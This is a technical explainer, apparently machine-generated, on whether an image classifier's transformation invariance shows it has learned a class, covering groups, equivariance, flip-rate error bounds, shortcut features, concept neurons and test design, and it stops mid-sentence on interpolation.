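# Transformation invariance as evidence that a classifier has learned a concept

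## Classifiers, transformations and the meaning of invariance

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as dog, cat or lorry. Transformation invariance means that the classifier gives the same output after a specified change to the picture, such as shifting it by a few pixels or turning it on its side. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after such changes, so researchers often take stable predictions as a sign that a classifier has learned what a dog is. Judging that evidence requires knowing which output stayed the same, under which changes and for which pictures, and what it would mean for a classifier to have learned a class.

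### From pixels to a predicted class

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel (three numbers per pixel for a colour picture). The classifier is a function f on such grids. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps called layers. A training procedure sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, by reducing its errors on a collection of labelled pictures.

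Towards the end of the chain, the network computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the predicted class, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 7 and 5 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

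It often helps to split the network f near its end into two functions, f1 followed by f2. The feature extractor f1 turns the picture into a list of numbers called features, and the classifying layer f2 computes the logits and probabilities from that list. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) splits ResNet-50, a widely used network, this way. There, f1 is everything before the final layer, and it outputs 2,048 features.

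Networks differ mainly in how they compute the features. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each place matches each filter. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and combines information from them using a weighting operation called attention. A vision-language model learns from pictures together with text. It can classify by matching a picture to written class names or by answering a question in words. When it answers in words, the user may not see any probabilities.

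### Transformations, groups and orbits

A four-pixel picture with brightnesses 3 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row can be written as 3 1 / 0 0. A quarter turn clockwise moves each pixel to the next corner and gives 0 3 / 0 1. A second quarter turn gives 0 0 / 1 3, a third gives 1 0 / 3 0, and a fourth brings back the original.

The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form what mathematicians call a group. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, list the conditions:

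- any two transformations in the set, one after the other, amount to a third that is also in the set;
- in a longer series, it makes no difference how one brackets the steps;
- one member of the set, the identity, changes nothing;
- every member has an inverse in the set that undoes it.

For instance, a quarter turn followed by a half turn is a three-quarter turn, and a three-quarter turn undoes a quarter turn. If g is a transformation in the group and x is a picture, gx is the picture you get by applying g to x. The orbit of x is the set of pictures gx for all g in the group. The four-pixel picture has four pictures in its orbit. A uniformly grey picture has only itself in its orbit, because turning doesn't change it, so any classifier would pass a rotation test on it.

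The definition of a group does not guarantee that all members of an orbit belong to the same class. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an insect, which is still the same insect when rotated by 90 degrees. But in *The geometry of invariant learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) point out that rotation can make a handwritten 6 look very like a 9. A transformation that leaves the true class unchanged is called label-preserving, and deciding which transformations qualify requires knowledge of the task.

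Many changes of practical interest do not form a group. Tilts of up to 10 degrees either way do not, because two tilts of 8 degrees can combine into one of 16, which is outside the range. Heavy blurring and cropping destroy information, so no transformation can undo them. Kvinge and colleagues mention changes of background as a case with no known underlying group. In these cases, "orbit" can still refer to all the versions of a picture that the chosen set of changes can produce, and the definition of invariance stays the same.

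### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant to a group if f(gx) = f(x) for every picture x and every g in the group. Equivalently, f is constant on each orbit. It may also take the same value on different orbits, so a function that returns "dog" for every picture satisfies the definition.

Equivariance is broader than invariance. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if f(gx) = g f(x), meaning that transforming the picture and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. For example, a function that returns the position of the brightest pixel is equivariant to quarter turns. On the four-pixel picture it returns "top left", and after a clockwise quarter turn it returns "top right", which is where the turn moves the top left corner. An object detector, which draws boxes around the things it finds, should also be equivariant,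 with the boxes turning as the picture turns.

The g on the right-hand side acts on outputs, and it may act on them differently from how it acts on pictures. If it leaves every output unchanged, the equation becomes f(gx) = f(x). Invariance is therefore a special case of equivariance, as Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*.

Engineers use equivariant layers to build invariance into a network. When a picture shifts, the map of filter responses in a convolutional layer shifts with it, except near the edges. If the network then adds up the responses over all positions, the shift does not change the total. Ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation. A filter that detects horizontal edges misses them after a quarter turn makes them vertical, so the network detects them only if it also has a filter for vertical edges. Cohen and Welling designed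 layers that apply each filter in all four orientations, which makes the layers equivariant to quarter turns.

The other common route leaves the network's design alone and works on the training data. Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training pictures to the training set, each with the label of its original. With m labelled pictures Z₁, …, Zₘ and n randomly drawn transformations G₁, …, Gₙ, training then minimises, in the notation of Bouyahia and colleagues,

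(1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(w, GⱼZᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the network with weights w is on one labelled picture. Every term in this sum rewards a correct answer on one copy. No term compares two copies with each other, so a network can reach a low loss by learning each orientation separately, as if an upright dog and a dog on its side were two kinds of thing that happen to share a name.

### Same class, same probabilities, same features

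Papers differ on which classifier output must satisfy f(gx) = f(x). *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) requires the logits to be invariant. *Group-invariant Coresets for Data-efficient Active Learning* (2026) requires the probabilities to be invariant, so the predicted class is invariant too.

The four-pixel picture also shows that the converse is false. Suppose classifiers A and B each decide whether a lamp is lit. They share a feature extractor that computes two features, the sum of the top row and the sum of the bottom row, and their logit for "unlit" is always 0. The logit for "lit" is top + bottom − 2 in classifier A and top + bottom/2 − 1 in classifier B.

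| Clockwise turn | Picture | Features (top, bottom) | A: probability of "lit" | B: probability of "lit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 1 / 0 0 | 4, 0 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 90° | 0 3 / 0 1 | 3, 1 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 180° | 0 0 / 1 3 | 0, 4 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 270° | 1 0 / 3 0 | 1, 3 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Both classifiers predict "lit" in every orientation, so their predicted classes are invariant on this orbit. B's probabilities are not invariant, because its confidence varies between 0.73 and 0.95. A's probabilities are invariant, although the features used to compute them change with every turn. Invariant logits guarantee invariant probabilities, but the converse does not hold, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

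Kvinge and colleagues state a two-part proposition relating features to predictions. If f1 is invariant, then f is invariant, because f(gx) = f2(f1(gx)) = f2(f1(x)) = f(x). But f can be invariant when neither f1 nor f2 is. Their counterexample uses pairs of numbers and a group that either swaps the two or leaves them in place. Let f1(x, y) = (2x, y) and f2(u, v) = (u + 2v)/4. The first function doubles x and the second doubles the other entry, so f(x, y) = (2x + 2y)/4, the average of x and y, which a swap doesn't change. Yet f1 sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the swapped pair (0, 1) to (0, 1), so the features change in a way that can't be detected from the average alone.

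The guarantee in the first part also holds only if the features are exactly invariant. If they shift even slightly, the predicted class can change for a picture near the border between two classes.

Trained networks show the same gap. Moskalev and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits in four orientations, leaving out the 9 because it could be confused with the 6. Networks trained with augmentation labelled 94.0% of test pictures correctly, compared with 94.6% for networks with built-in invariance to quarter turns. The researchers then computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a decision, and rotated the maps to a common orientation. The average similarity between maps for the same digit was 1.00 with built-in invariance and 0.17 with augmentation. In the augmented networks, different orientations of one digit could have very different features and still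 be classified correctly. These were very simple five-layer networks, and a saliency map depends on the method that produces it, so the 0.17 is no guide to larger models. But the result does show that networks can be almost equally accurate over an orbit while working quite differently inside.

Kvinge and colleagues found a cruder example in untrained convolutional networks with random weights. Their probabilities were more invariant under rotation than those of trained networks, but their features were much less invariant.

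### Any picture, or only familiar ones

The definition of invariance covers every picture x, which is a demanding requirement. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, distinguish two kinds of system. A fully translation-invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and a shifted version of it. Their example is a classifier that uses only the picture's power spectrum, which records how much coarse and fine detail the picture contains but not where it is. A partially invariant system does so only for patterns that appeared in training or resemble ones that did. Their example is a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that compares each new input with stored training examples. Augmentation makes it invariant to shifts of those examples but does not guarantee invariance for other patterns. The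 same distinction applies to rotation or any other change.

Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, shifted each by a single pixel, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They also scored each photograph by its similarity to the ten nearest pictures in the training set. The predicted class almost never changed for photographs close to the training pictures, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least similar ones. They attribute this to how people take photographs. Almost every Tibetan terrier in ImageNet, for example, appears in a centred close-up of the face, so a network can do well in training while being invariant only within that narrow range.

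They got full invariance to shifts from a different design. Most convolutional networks subsample, which means they keep only some of the positions as the picture passes through the layers, so a one-pixel shift can change what they keep. A small network without subsampling, trained on the tiny pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection, was exactly invariant to shifts, even for pictures of sizes absent from its training. The ImageNet networks date from the mid-2010s, so the 30% should not be read as a current figure. Their age doesn't change the practical point that full and partial invariance give the same test result on pictures that resemble the training set, so only unfamiliar pictures can distinguish them.

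### Two senses of having learned a class

A classifier can be invariant but wrong. For example, one that labels a dog "cat" in all four orientations is invariant on that orbit. Even a classifier that is both correct and invariant may have learned the class in one sense but not in another.

A classifier has learned a class in the behavioural sense if it gives the right label across the ordinary variation of that class. For example, it correctly labels dogs of different breeds, in different poses, places and light. It has learned the class in the basis sense if its predictions are based on the features that make something a member of the class.

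In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so the network could sort the pictures by shape, number of white pixels or location. It used location, and did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the researchers controlled for location.

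The location rule still classifies a star correctly after a half turn, which moves it from the top right to the bottom left, where stars also appeared in training. A quarter turn moves it to the bottom right, where moons appeared, so the prediction changes. The pixel-counting rule gives the same prediction after any turn, and after any shift that keeps the object in the frame, though it has nothing to do with shape. If all stars were larger than all moons, that rule would fully satisfy the behavioural sense but still fail the basis sense, and it would misclassify the first small star.

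White pixels and location are shortcut features here, because they correlate with the class in the data but don't determine whether something belongs to it. The standard example in photographs is grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grassland, fail on a cow on a beach, and may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

The basis sense is the more demanding of the two and the harder to define. Everyone agrees that shape should distinguish stars from moons, but nobody can list all the features that should identify a dog, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is intended depends on the observer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and proposes a comparative one. One feature is a shortcut relative to another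 if the network wrongly relies on it more, as shown by its performance on samples where the two features conflict. In the toy problem, such a sample would be a star drawn at the size of a moon and in a moon's usual place.

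## Why stable predictions are taken as evidence of a learned class

An easy way to test a classifier without labels is to tilt a photograph of a dog and see whether the predicted class changes. A change means, almost by definition, that the classifier has made a mistake, but a stable prediction is much less conclusive evidence that it has learned the class.

### What the best possible classifier would do

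P(y|x) is the probability that a picture looking exactly like x belongs to class y. The classifier with the fewest errors, called the Bayes classifier, always picks the most probable class, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. If every class has the same probability for x as for the transformed picture gx, the Bayes classifier gives both pictures the same label, leaving ties aside. A classifier that labels them differently then disagrees with the Bayes classifier on at least one of them.

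The condition is that P(y|x) = P(y|gx) for every class y. For a clear photograph that could only show a dog, this amounts to saying that the transformation doesn't change what the object is. For an ambiguous picture, a transformation can leave the object unchanged and still change the class probabilities. *Invariant Operators, Small Samples, and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Shi and Manduchi) gives a colour example in which two objects reflect different amounts of light. Moving the lamp doesn't turn one object into the other, but it changes the brightness, which is evidence of which object is in the picture.

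Suppose a collection has equal numbers of pale and dark stones, and a photographer uses bright light 60% of the time. A pale stone has brightness 3 in bright light and 2 in dim light, and a dark stone has 2 and 1. A photograph of brightness 2 shows a dark stone with probability 0.6, so the Bayes classifier labels it "dark". If the photographer dims the lamp over a pale stone, the brightness drops from 3 to 2 and the Bayes classifier's prediction changes from "pale" to "dark", although the stone is the same. The Bayes classifier is wrong on 20% of photographs, which are those of pale stones in dim light. A classifier that has to ignore brightness is wrong on 50%, because it has no other information.

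Shi and Manduchi prove that forcing a classifier to treat all members of an orbit alike can never lower the Bayes error and usually raises it. In their example, with two overlapping classes and two measurements, ignoring one measurement raised the lowest possible error rate from 0.36 to 0.40. With fewer than about 11 training samples, however, the classifier that ignored a measurement did better because it had less to learn. So invariance can also be useful when the condition fails, but then it makes up for scarce data and is not evidence about the ideal classifier.

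The condition can also fail because the transformation changes the class or produces a picture that never occurs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish these cases by rotating handwritten digits 180 degrees. A 0 stays a 0, so they call invariance "correct". A 6 becomes a 9, so invariance is "incorrect". An upside-down 4 is not a digit people write, so the rotation takes the picture outside the data, and they call this case "extrinsic".

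Turning photographs of lorries upside down is an example of the extrinsic case. If gx never occurs, the data assign no class probabilities to it, so a classifier can give any answer there without raising its error rate on the data. A changed prediction on an upside-down lorry then counts against the claim that the classifier knows what a lorry is, but not against its usefulness for ordinary photographs, because knowing what a lorry is requires more than a low error rate on the data.

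Invariance is incorrect when the transformation changes an input's true label, and it then forces the classifier to make errors. Wang and colleagues describe two inputs that a transformation swaps, with different true labels, making up 0.3 and 0.4 of the data. An invariant classifier must give both the same label, so even if it picks the label of the more common input, it gets at least 0.3 of the data wrong. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) restates the bound for orbits of any size. The error is at least the total probability of the inputs whose label differs from the majority label of their orbit.

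### What a flip proves

A simpler argument dispenses with class probabilities and assumes only that x and gx have the same true label. If the classifier gives them different labels, at most one of the two can be right, so every flip contains at least one error. Let e be the error rate on the original pictures and e′ the error rate on the transformed ones. Then

flip rate ≤ e + e′.

Suppose you transform 1,000 pictures and the predicted class changes for 200 of them. The classifier made at least 200 errors in 2,000 predictions, so its average error rate is at least 10%. You can work this out without labelling any pictures. If you have labels for the originals and the classifier gets 4% of them wrong, its error rate on the transformed pictures is at least 16%.

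The same counting argument applies to longer orbits. If a classifier labels four orientations of one picture "dog", "dog", "cat" and "wolf", at most two of the four labels are right. In general, the error rate over an orbit is at least one minus the share of the most common prediction.

No real set of transformations preserves every label. If g changes the true class of a share d of the pictures, some flips are correct, and the inequality becomes flip rate ≤ e + e′ + d. If the flip rate is 20% and d is 5%, the average of the error rates e and e′ is at least 7.5%.

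The bound does not distinguish errors that a better classifier would avoid from errors that no classifier could avoid. In the example of the stones, even the Bayes classifier changes its prediction when the lamp dims, and it is wrong about the pale stone in dim light. So a classifier can have a flip rate above zero on ambiguous pictures even if it has learned everything it can from the data.

### Why agreement proves less

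The inequality does not work in reverse, because a classifier can have a low flip rate and a high error rate. A classifier that labels every picture "dog" has a flip rate of zero, and with ten equally common classes it is wrong 90% of the time. Shi and Manduchi call such a constant function the trivial invariant. A classifier that separates cats from dogs perfectly but swaps their names also has a flip rate of zero, and it is always wrong.

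A proof that stable predictions are also correct needs something besides stability, such as labels. *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2017) assumes that all transformed versions of a picture share a class, that the classifier labels every training picture correctly by some margin, and that its scores don't change too steeply with the input. The paper then bounds the gap between the classifier's error on the training pictures and its error on new ones. For a classifier invariant to T transformations, this bound can be smaller by a factor of up to √T, because one training picture can be as informative as T. With the four quarter turns, that factor is at most 2. The result relies heavily on the training labels, so it doesn't cover a constant classifier, which is invariant but can't correctly label pictures from more than one class.

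Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, use assumptions about the data in place of labels. They call two pictures neighbours if a transformed version of one matches a transformed version of the other, up to a little noise. Their main assumption, expansion, is that when you add its neighbours, any set containing up to half of a class either grows by a factor of at least c > 1 or fills the class. They also assume that the transformations rarely move a picture from one class into another, and they require the classifier to use each label often enough.

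Suppose c is 1.5 and a classifier labels 30% of dogs "cat" and the rest "dog". The mislabelled dogs and their neighbours make up at least 45% of all dogs, so at least 15% of dogs are labelled "dog" but have a neighbour labelled "cat". The version that two such neighbours share can have only one label, so the prediction flips for at least one of them. A border that runs through the middle of a class therefore causes flips. A classifier with almost no flips must have its borders between the classes, and Wei and colleagues prove that it then sorts the pictures almost correctly. It may still have the class names swapped, which no test without labels could detect.

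This is the best case for the inference, but it rests on demanding assumptions. Wei and colleagues count a picture as stable only if its prediction stays the same under every transformation in the set, so a low rate of changed predictions under randomly drawn transformations is weaker evidence. Expansion must also hold for the whole population of pictures. A tester can't confirm this from a sample, because individual photographs are too far apart to be neighbours. The researchers supported the assumption by using BigGAN, an image generator, to search for the missing neighbours.

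Small shifts and slight noise probably do not connect a close-up of a terrier's face to a picture of a terrier running away from the camera. If they don't, a classifier can be perfectly stable on both kinds of picture and still be wrong about one of them. Stronger transformations connect more pictures, but they are also more likely to connect a dog to a wolf.

### How much a pass should count

Agreement can still make it more probable that a classifier has learned a class. How much more depends on how often a classifier that had learned something else would have passed. Take the basis sense of "learned", and let the only alternative be a shortcut feature. Bayes' rule then gives

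odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | class learned) / P(pass | shortcut learned).

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a classifier passes the invariance test if it has learned the class, divided by the probability that it passes if it relies on a shortcut. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely before the test, and a classifier that has learned the class passes with probability 0.9. If a shortcut classifier passes with probability 0.8, the ratio is 1.125, and a pass raises the probability that the classifier has learned the class from 0.50 to 0.53. If a shortcut classifier passes with probability 0.3, the ratio is 3, and a pass raises that probability to 0.75.

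| Test | Pass if class learned | Pass if shortcut learned | Probability of "learned" after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the shortcut | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Hard for the shortcut | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Invariance built into the network | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | cannot fail |

The last row applies to networks that are invariant by design, such as those that treat all four orientations alike. They pass the rotation test before any training, so passing is not evidence of what they learned. Training a network on rotated copies also weakens the evidence, though less, because it makes the network more likely to pass regardless of which features it uses.

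The probabilities in the table are invented, and for a real classifier the third column is the hardest to fill in. One way to estimate it is to plant a shortcut in the training data, as in the stars and moons problem, and run the test on the resulting classifier. In that problem, passing a quarter-turn test is strong evidence against the location rule but no evidence against the pixel-counting rule.

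Many easy tests together may still provide little evidence. Ten independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the probability that the classifier has learned the class from 0.50 to 0.76. But a shortcut that keeps predictions stable under a five-pixel shift will very probably do so under a six-pixel shift, so ten shift tests may be worth little more than one. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one in five classifiers trained on such data learns the class, a pass on the hard test raises the probability to only 0.43, and a shortcut is still more likely.

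### Buckner on abstraction

Some philosophers regard tolerance to transformations as part of having a general idea. In the seventeenth century, John Locke asked how anyone forms the idea of a triangle from particular triangles with different angles and sides. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks offer an answer, which he calls transformational abstraction.

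Pooling units in these networks take the responses of filters for one feature, such as an edge, at nearby positions and orientations, and pass on only the strongest. Later layers therefore receive the edge's approximate position and orientation, but not the exact ones. After many rounds of this, the front and back views of a cat are closer together in the network's features than the front views of a cat and a dog, even if the two front views are more alike as raw images.

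Buckner uses this to define abstraction. For a given set of classification tasks, one format is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that the tasks require it to overcome. He requires tolerance rather than exact invariance because everyday categories such as chairs have no feature that all members share. The definition has to be relative to tasks because a format that represented every picture by the same number would tolerate all variation but couldn't be used to tell a chair from a table.

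Buckner says he is explaining how networks form their own category representations. He leaves aside concepts in the stricter sense, which have shared and objective standards of correctness. His networks could have learned a class in the behavioural sense only.

Buckner also has to deal with adversarial examples, which are pictures with a little added noise that people hardly notice but that makes a network confidently change its answer. The noise doesn't change the true class, so every such change is an error. Buckner concedes that networks differ from human perception here, and limits his claim to natural images and broad patterns of judgement. That limit is reasonable in a theory of how mammals sort what they see, but it is less helpful for judging whether a particular classifier has learned what a dog is, because a picture of a dog with added noise still shows a dog.

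### Neurons that respond to one person

Researchers draw the same inference about single neurons and single units in artificial networks. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Lee and colleagues (2009) state the premise that, for many tasks, the ideal feature would be invariant to factors such as lighting and viewing angle.

The best-known case comes from the human brain. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe for medical reasons. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had set off a response.

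They recorded 993 units, each a single neuron or a small group whose signals the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture. One unit fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for almost none of the other 80.

The researchers scored each responsive unit by the probability that it responds more strongly to a random picture of the person than to a random picture of something else. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit with no preference scores 0.5. They called a unit invariant if it scored higher for the real set of pictures than for each of 99 sets of randomly chosen pictures. Of the 132 units, 51 were invariant, while chance alone should produce only a handful.

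To count as invariant here, a neuron must be selective as well as satisfy f(gx) = f(x). A neuron that fired equally for every picture would satisfy the equation but would score 0.5 and fail the test.

The pictures of one person also differed far more than shifted or tilted copies of a single picture would. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and the letters of her name. It did not respond to other women in the same costume. Eight units responded selectively to both a person and that person's name. A neuron that detected a hairstyle or a face shape might respond to the photographs, but we would not expect it to respond to written letters. A response to the name therefore gives a higher likelihood ratio in favor of the concept than a response to another photograph does.

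One unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, and the researchers scored the two buildings as one. The unit's response was stable across pictures that the patient had wrongly grouped together.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggest that such responses arise when people repeatedly encounter pictures and words associated with the same person. The neurons may therefore be involved in memory more than in recognition. Rey, Gori and colleagues, who later tested written and spoken names, take a similar view. They argue that these neurons mostly leave out sensory detail, which the neocortex must supply for a full memory.

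### Too few pictures

One objection to all such tests is that they sample very few stimuli. A session in the 2005 study used about 89 pictures, with varied views of 14 people or things. The Aniston unit might also have responded to a hundred other people the patient was not shown. The researchers raise this objection themselves and strengthen it. If each neuron responded to only one of the thousands of people a patient knows, they argue, a half-hour search would hardly ever find that person. Their many successful searches suggest that each cell responds to several things, and eight of the 51 invariant units did respond to two.

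The evidence still supports the narrower claim that these units respond to very different pictures of one person and to few of the other pictures in the session. This rules out a simple visual feature as the common cause, but it does not show that a unit detects only that person.

Researchers can show a unit in an artificial network as many pictures as they like. *Curve Detectors* uses this to study units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. The paper presents its tests with synthetic pictures as the most compelling evidence that the units are invariant to changes that should not matter. Synthetic pictures let the experimenter change one property and hold the others fixed, which photographs seldom allow.

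Each unit responds most strongly to curves in certain orientations, so it is not invariant to rotation, but together the units cover all orientations. When the picture rotates, a different unit responds most strongly, so the set behaves equivariantly.

The researchers looked for a second function by sorting pictures that activated the units at many strengths, including weakly, and concluded that any such function would have to be rare. If you inspect n randomly chosen pictures that activate a unit and find no exceptions to the first function, you can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 3/n of such pictures, or about 1% for 300 pictures.

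This is a good reply to the objection, but it covers only pictures like those sampled. As with the one-pixel shifts of ImageNet photographs, behaviour on familiar pictures doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Collecting examples also doesn't show which part of the picture the unit responds to. A unit that responds to a thousand dog heads may detect heads or only snouts. To find out which, researchers use feature visualisation, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the pixels of an artificial picture until the unit responds as strongly as possible. For one such unit, the resulting picture combined snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head, which suggests that the unit detects heads rather than only snouts.

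The nearest artificial counterpart of the Halle Berry neuron is in CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model. Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill*, a newsletter issue on work by Goh and colleagues (2021), describes a CLIP unit that responds to Spider-Man in photographs, in comic drawings and as text. A detector of red and blue fabric would not respond to all three. But units like this also respond weakly to things associated with their subject. Invariance across media is therefore strong evidence that a unit is not tied to one visual feature, but weaker evidence that it marks the boundary of a class.

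More recently, interpretability researchers have often studied learned features instead of single units. A learned feature is a pattern of activity across many units that an algorithm extracts from a layer. Researchers still name features largely from the same kinds of evidence, which are the pictures that activate them, feature visualisation and synthetic examples, and the same objection applies.

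A failed invariance test of single units is also weak evidence about the classifier as a whole. Networks can correctly classify transformed pictures of classes they saw transformed in training, even when their internal responses change with the transformation.

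## Choosing transformations that leave the class unchanged

If a classifier gives an image and its transformed version different labels, at least one label is certain to be wrong only if both images belong to the same class. Test set builders must therefore decide which transformations to allow for each class and how large they can be. The software that applies the transformation also matters, because rotating a photograph changes more than its angle.

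### Which changes preserve which classes

*A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) states that translation, rotation, flipping and even cropping should not affect a picture's label. This is roughly right for photographs of animals but wrong for many other tasks. In character recognition, as *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018) points out, mirroring a b turns it into a d, and rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

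Whether a transformation preserves the right answer also depends on the question. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about which of two objects is on the left. Mirroring the picture left to right reverses the right answer, so a good model should be equivariant here, changing its answer to match. An invariant model would be wrong half the time. If the question is which object is higher, the right answer stays the same when the picture is mirrored but changes when it is rotated 180 degrees.

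| Picture and question | Right answer after mirroring left to right | Right answer after a half turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0: which digit? | 0 | 0 |
| 8: which digit? | 8 | 8 |
| 6: which digit? | not a digit | 9 |
| b: which letter? | d | q |
| Dog: which animal? | dog | dog |
| Dog facing left: which way does it face? | right | right |
| Lamp above a table: is it above or below? | above | below |

The strength of the change also matters. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) notes that a large vertical shift can push the object out of the picture. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) describes a subtler case in photographs of house numbers, where an 8 that is half outside the frame looks like a 3. The researchers therefore removed horizontal shifts from their training transformations for these images. They also removed rotations, because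 a rotated 6 can look like a 9, but kept vertical shifts.

A transformed picture can also end up in no class at all. According to *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017), the transformations people choose almost never turn a plane into a car, but they often turn it into an unrecognisable image. A flipped prediction on such an image is neither right nor wrong, so it is best to exclude these images from the flip rate and report how many there were.

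A network could learn the permitted range for each class. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) rotated the training digits by different amounts depending on the class, and left the zeros unrotated because they look much the same at any angle. The model mostly learned smaller ranges for the classes that varied less in training. Using such ranges to build a test would be circular, because they describe how the training pictures vary. They could wrongly exclude a dog lying on its side because no training picture showed one.

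When it is unclear whether a transformation changes the class, people should label the transformed pictures. They should see each picture without its original, because someone who has just seen an upright 6 will probably read the turned one as a 6, and they should be able to answer "can't tell". The set should include some untransformed pictures to measure how often the annotators disagree with the recorded labels even without a transformation. If 6 of 200 transformed pictures have changed class, the estimate of d, the share of changed classes used in the bound on the flip rate, is 3% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 6%).

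Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, used a similar review for the opposite purpose, to collect pictures that people read differently after a half turn. Two annotators checked each picture, settled disagreements by discussion, and dropped any picture without a stable reading after the turn, which left 68 pictures. For printed strings, the researchers could use a rule instead. They reversed the order of the characters and replaced each with its upside-down counterpart, leaving out characters that have none. This turns the string "68" into "89". They remark that stable changes of meaning are rare among pictures, which suggests that a half turn changes the class of few ordinary photographs.

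### Three ways to shift a picture

Suppose a row of a scene has brightnesses 8 2 5 9 4 7, and the frame covers the middle four, 2 5 9 4. There are three common ways to move the content one pixel to the right.

| Method | Row after the shift | What leaves | What enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shift | 4 2 5 9 | nothing | nothing |
| Shift with black padding | 0 2 5 9 | 4 | a black pixel |
| Shift of the crop | 8 2 5 9 | 4 | 8, from the scene |

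Cyclic shifts lose no information and form a group, so they suit proofs and network designs. But they join the right edge of the picture to the left, so if a dog's tail touches the right edge, a shift to the right moves the end of the tail to the left side, which no camera would record. Padding avoids this but adds a black strip that grows with the shift.

Moving a crop inside a larger picture most closely imitates the movement of a real camera. When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the view on one side and a new part enters on the other, as Shifman and Weiss (2024) explain in *Lost in Translation*. They resize each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and move a 224 by 224 crop within it, which leaves room for 16 pixels either way from the centre, or 7% of the frame. They use only pictures in which the labelled object stays fully visible in every crop, so the label still applies.

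A classifier can pass a test that uses cyclic shifts and still fail one that uses shifted crops. One network that Shifman and Weiss tested is invariant to cyclic shifts by design, but for almost 3% of pictures, some one-pixel shift of the crop changed its predicted class.

Azulay and Weiss compared four protocols for a one-pixel change:

- *Crop:* they cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to 224 by 224, and repeated this with the square moved one pixel diagonally. The crop discards part of the photograph, and the two versions differ slightly at the edges. If the square is 448 pixels wide, the move amounts to only half a pixel after resizing.
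- *Black frame:* they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it somewhere in a black 224 by 224 frame, and moved it by one pixel. Both versions contain the whole photograph, but few training pictures look like this.
- *Filled frame:* they did the same but replaced the black with a blend of nearby colours.
- *Rescaling:* they left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

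People could hardly see the difference between the two versions of a picture under any protocol. But three networks changed their prediction for 6 to 7% of pictures under the crop protocol and 18 to 20% under the black-frame protocol, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing the protocol.

### Rotation, interpolation and blank corners

A quarter turn moves every pixel of a square picture exactly onto the position of another pixel. A turn of 10 degrees does not, so the software has to estimate brightnesses between pixels, which is called interpolation. Take the four-pixel picture 3 1 / 0 0 and a point 0.25 of a pixel to the right of the top left centre and 0.4 below it. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel and gives 3. Bilinear interpolation averages all four, weighting the closer ones more, and gives

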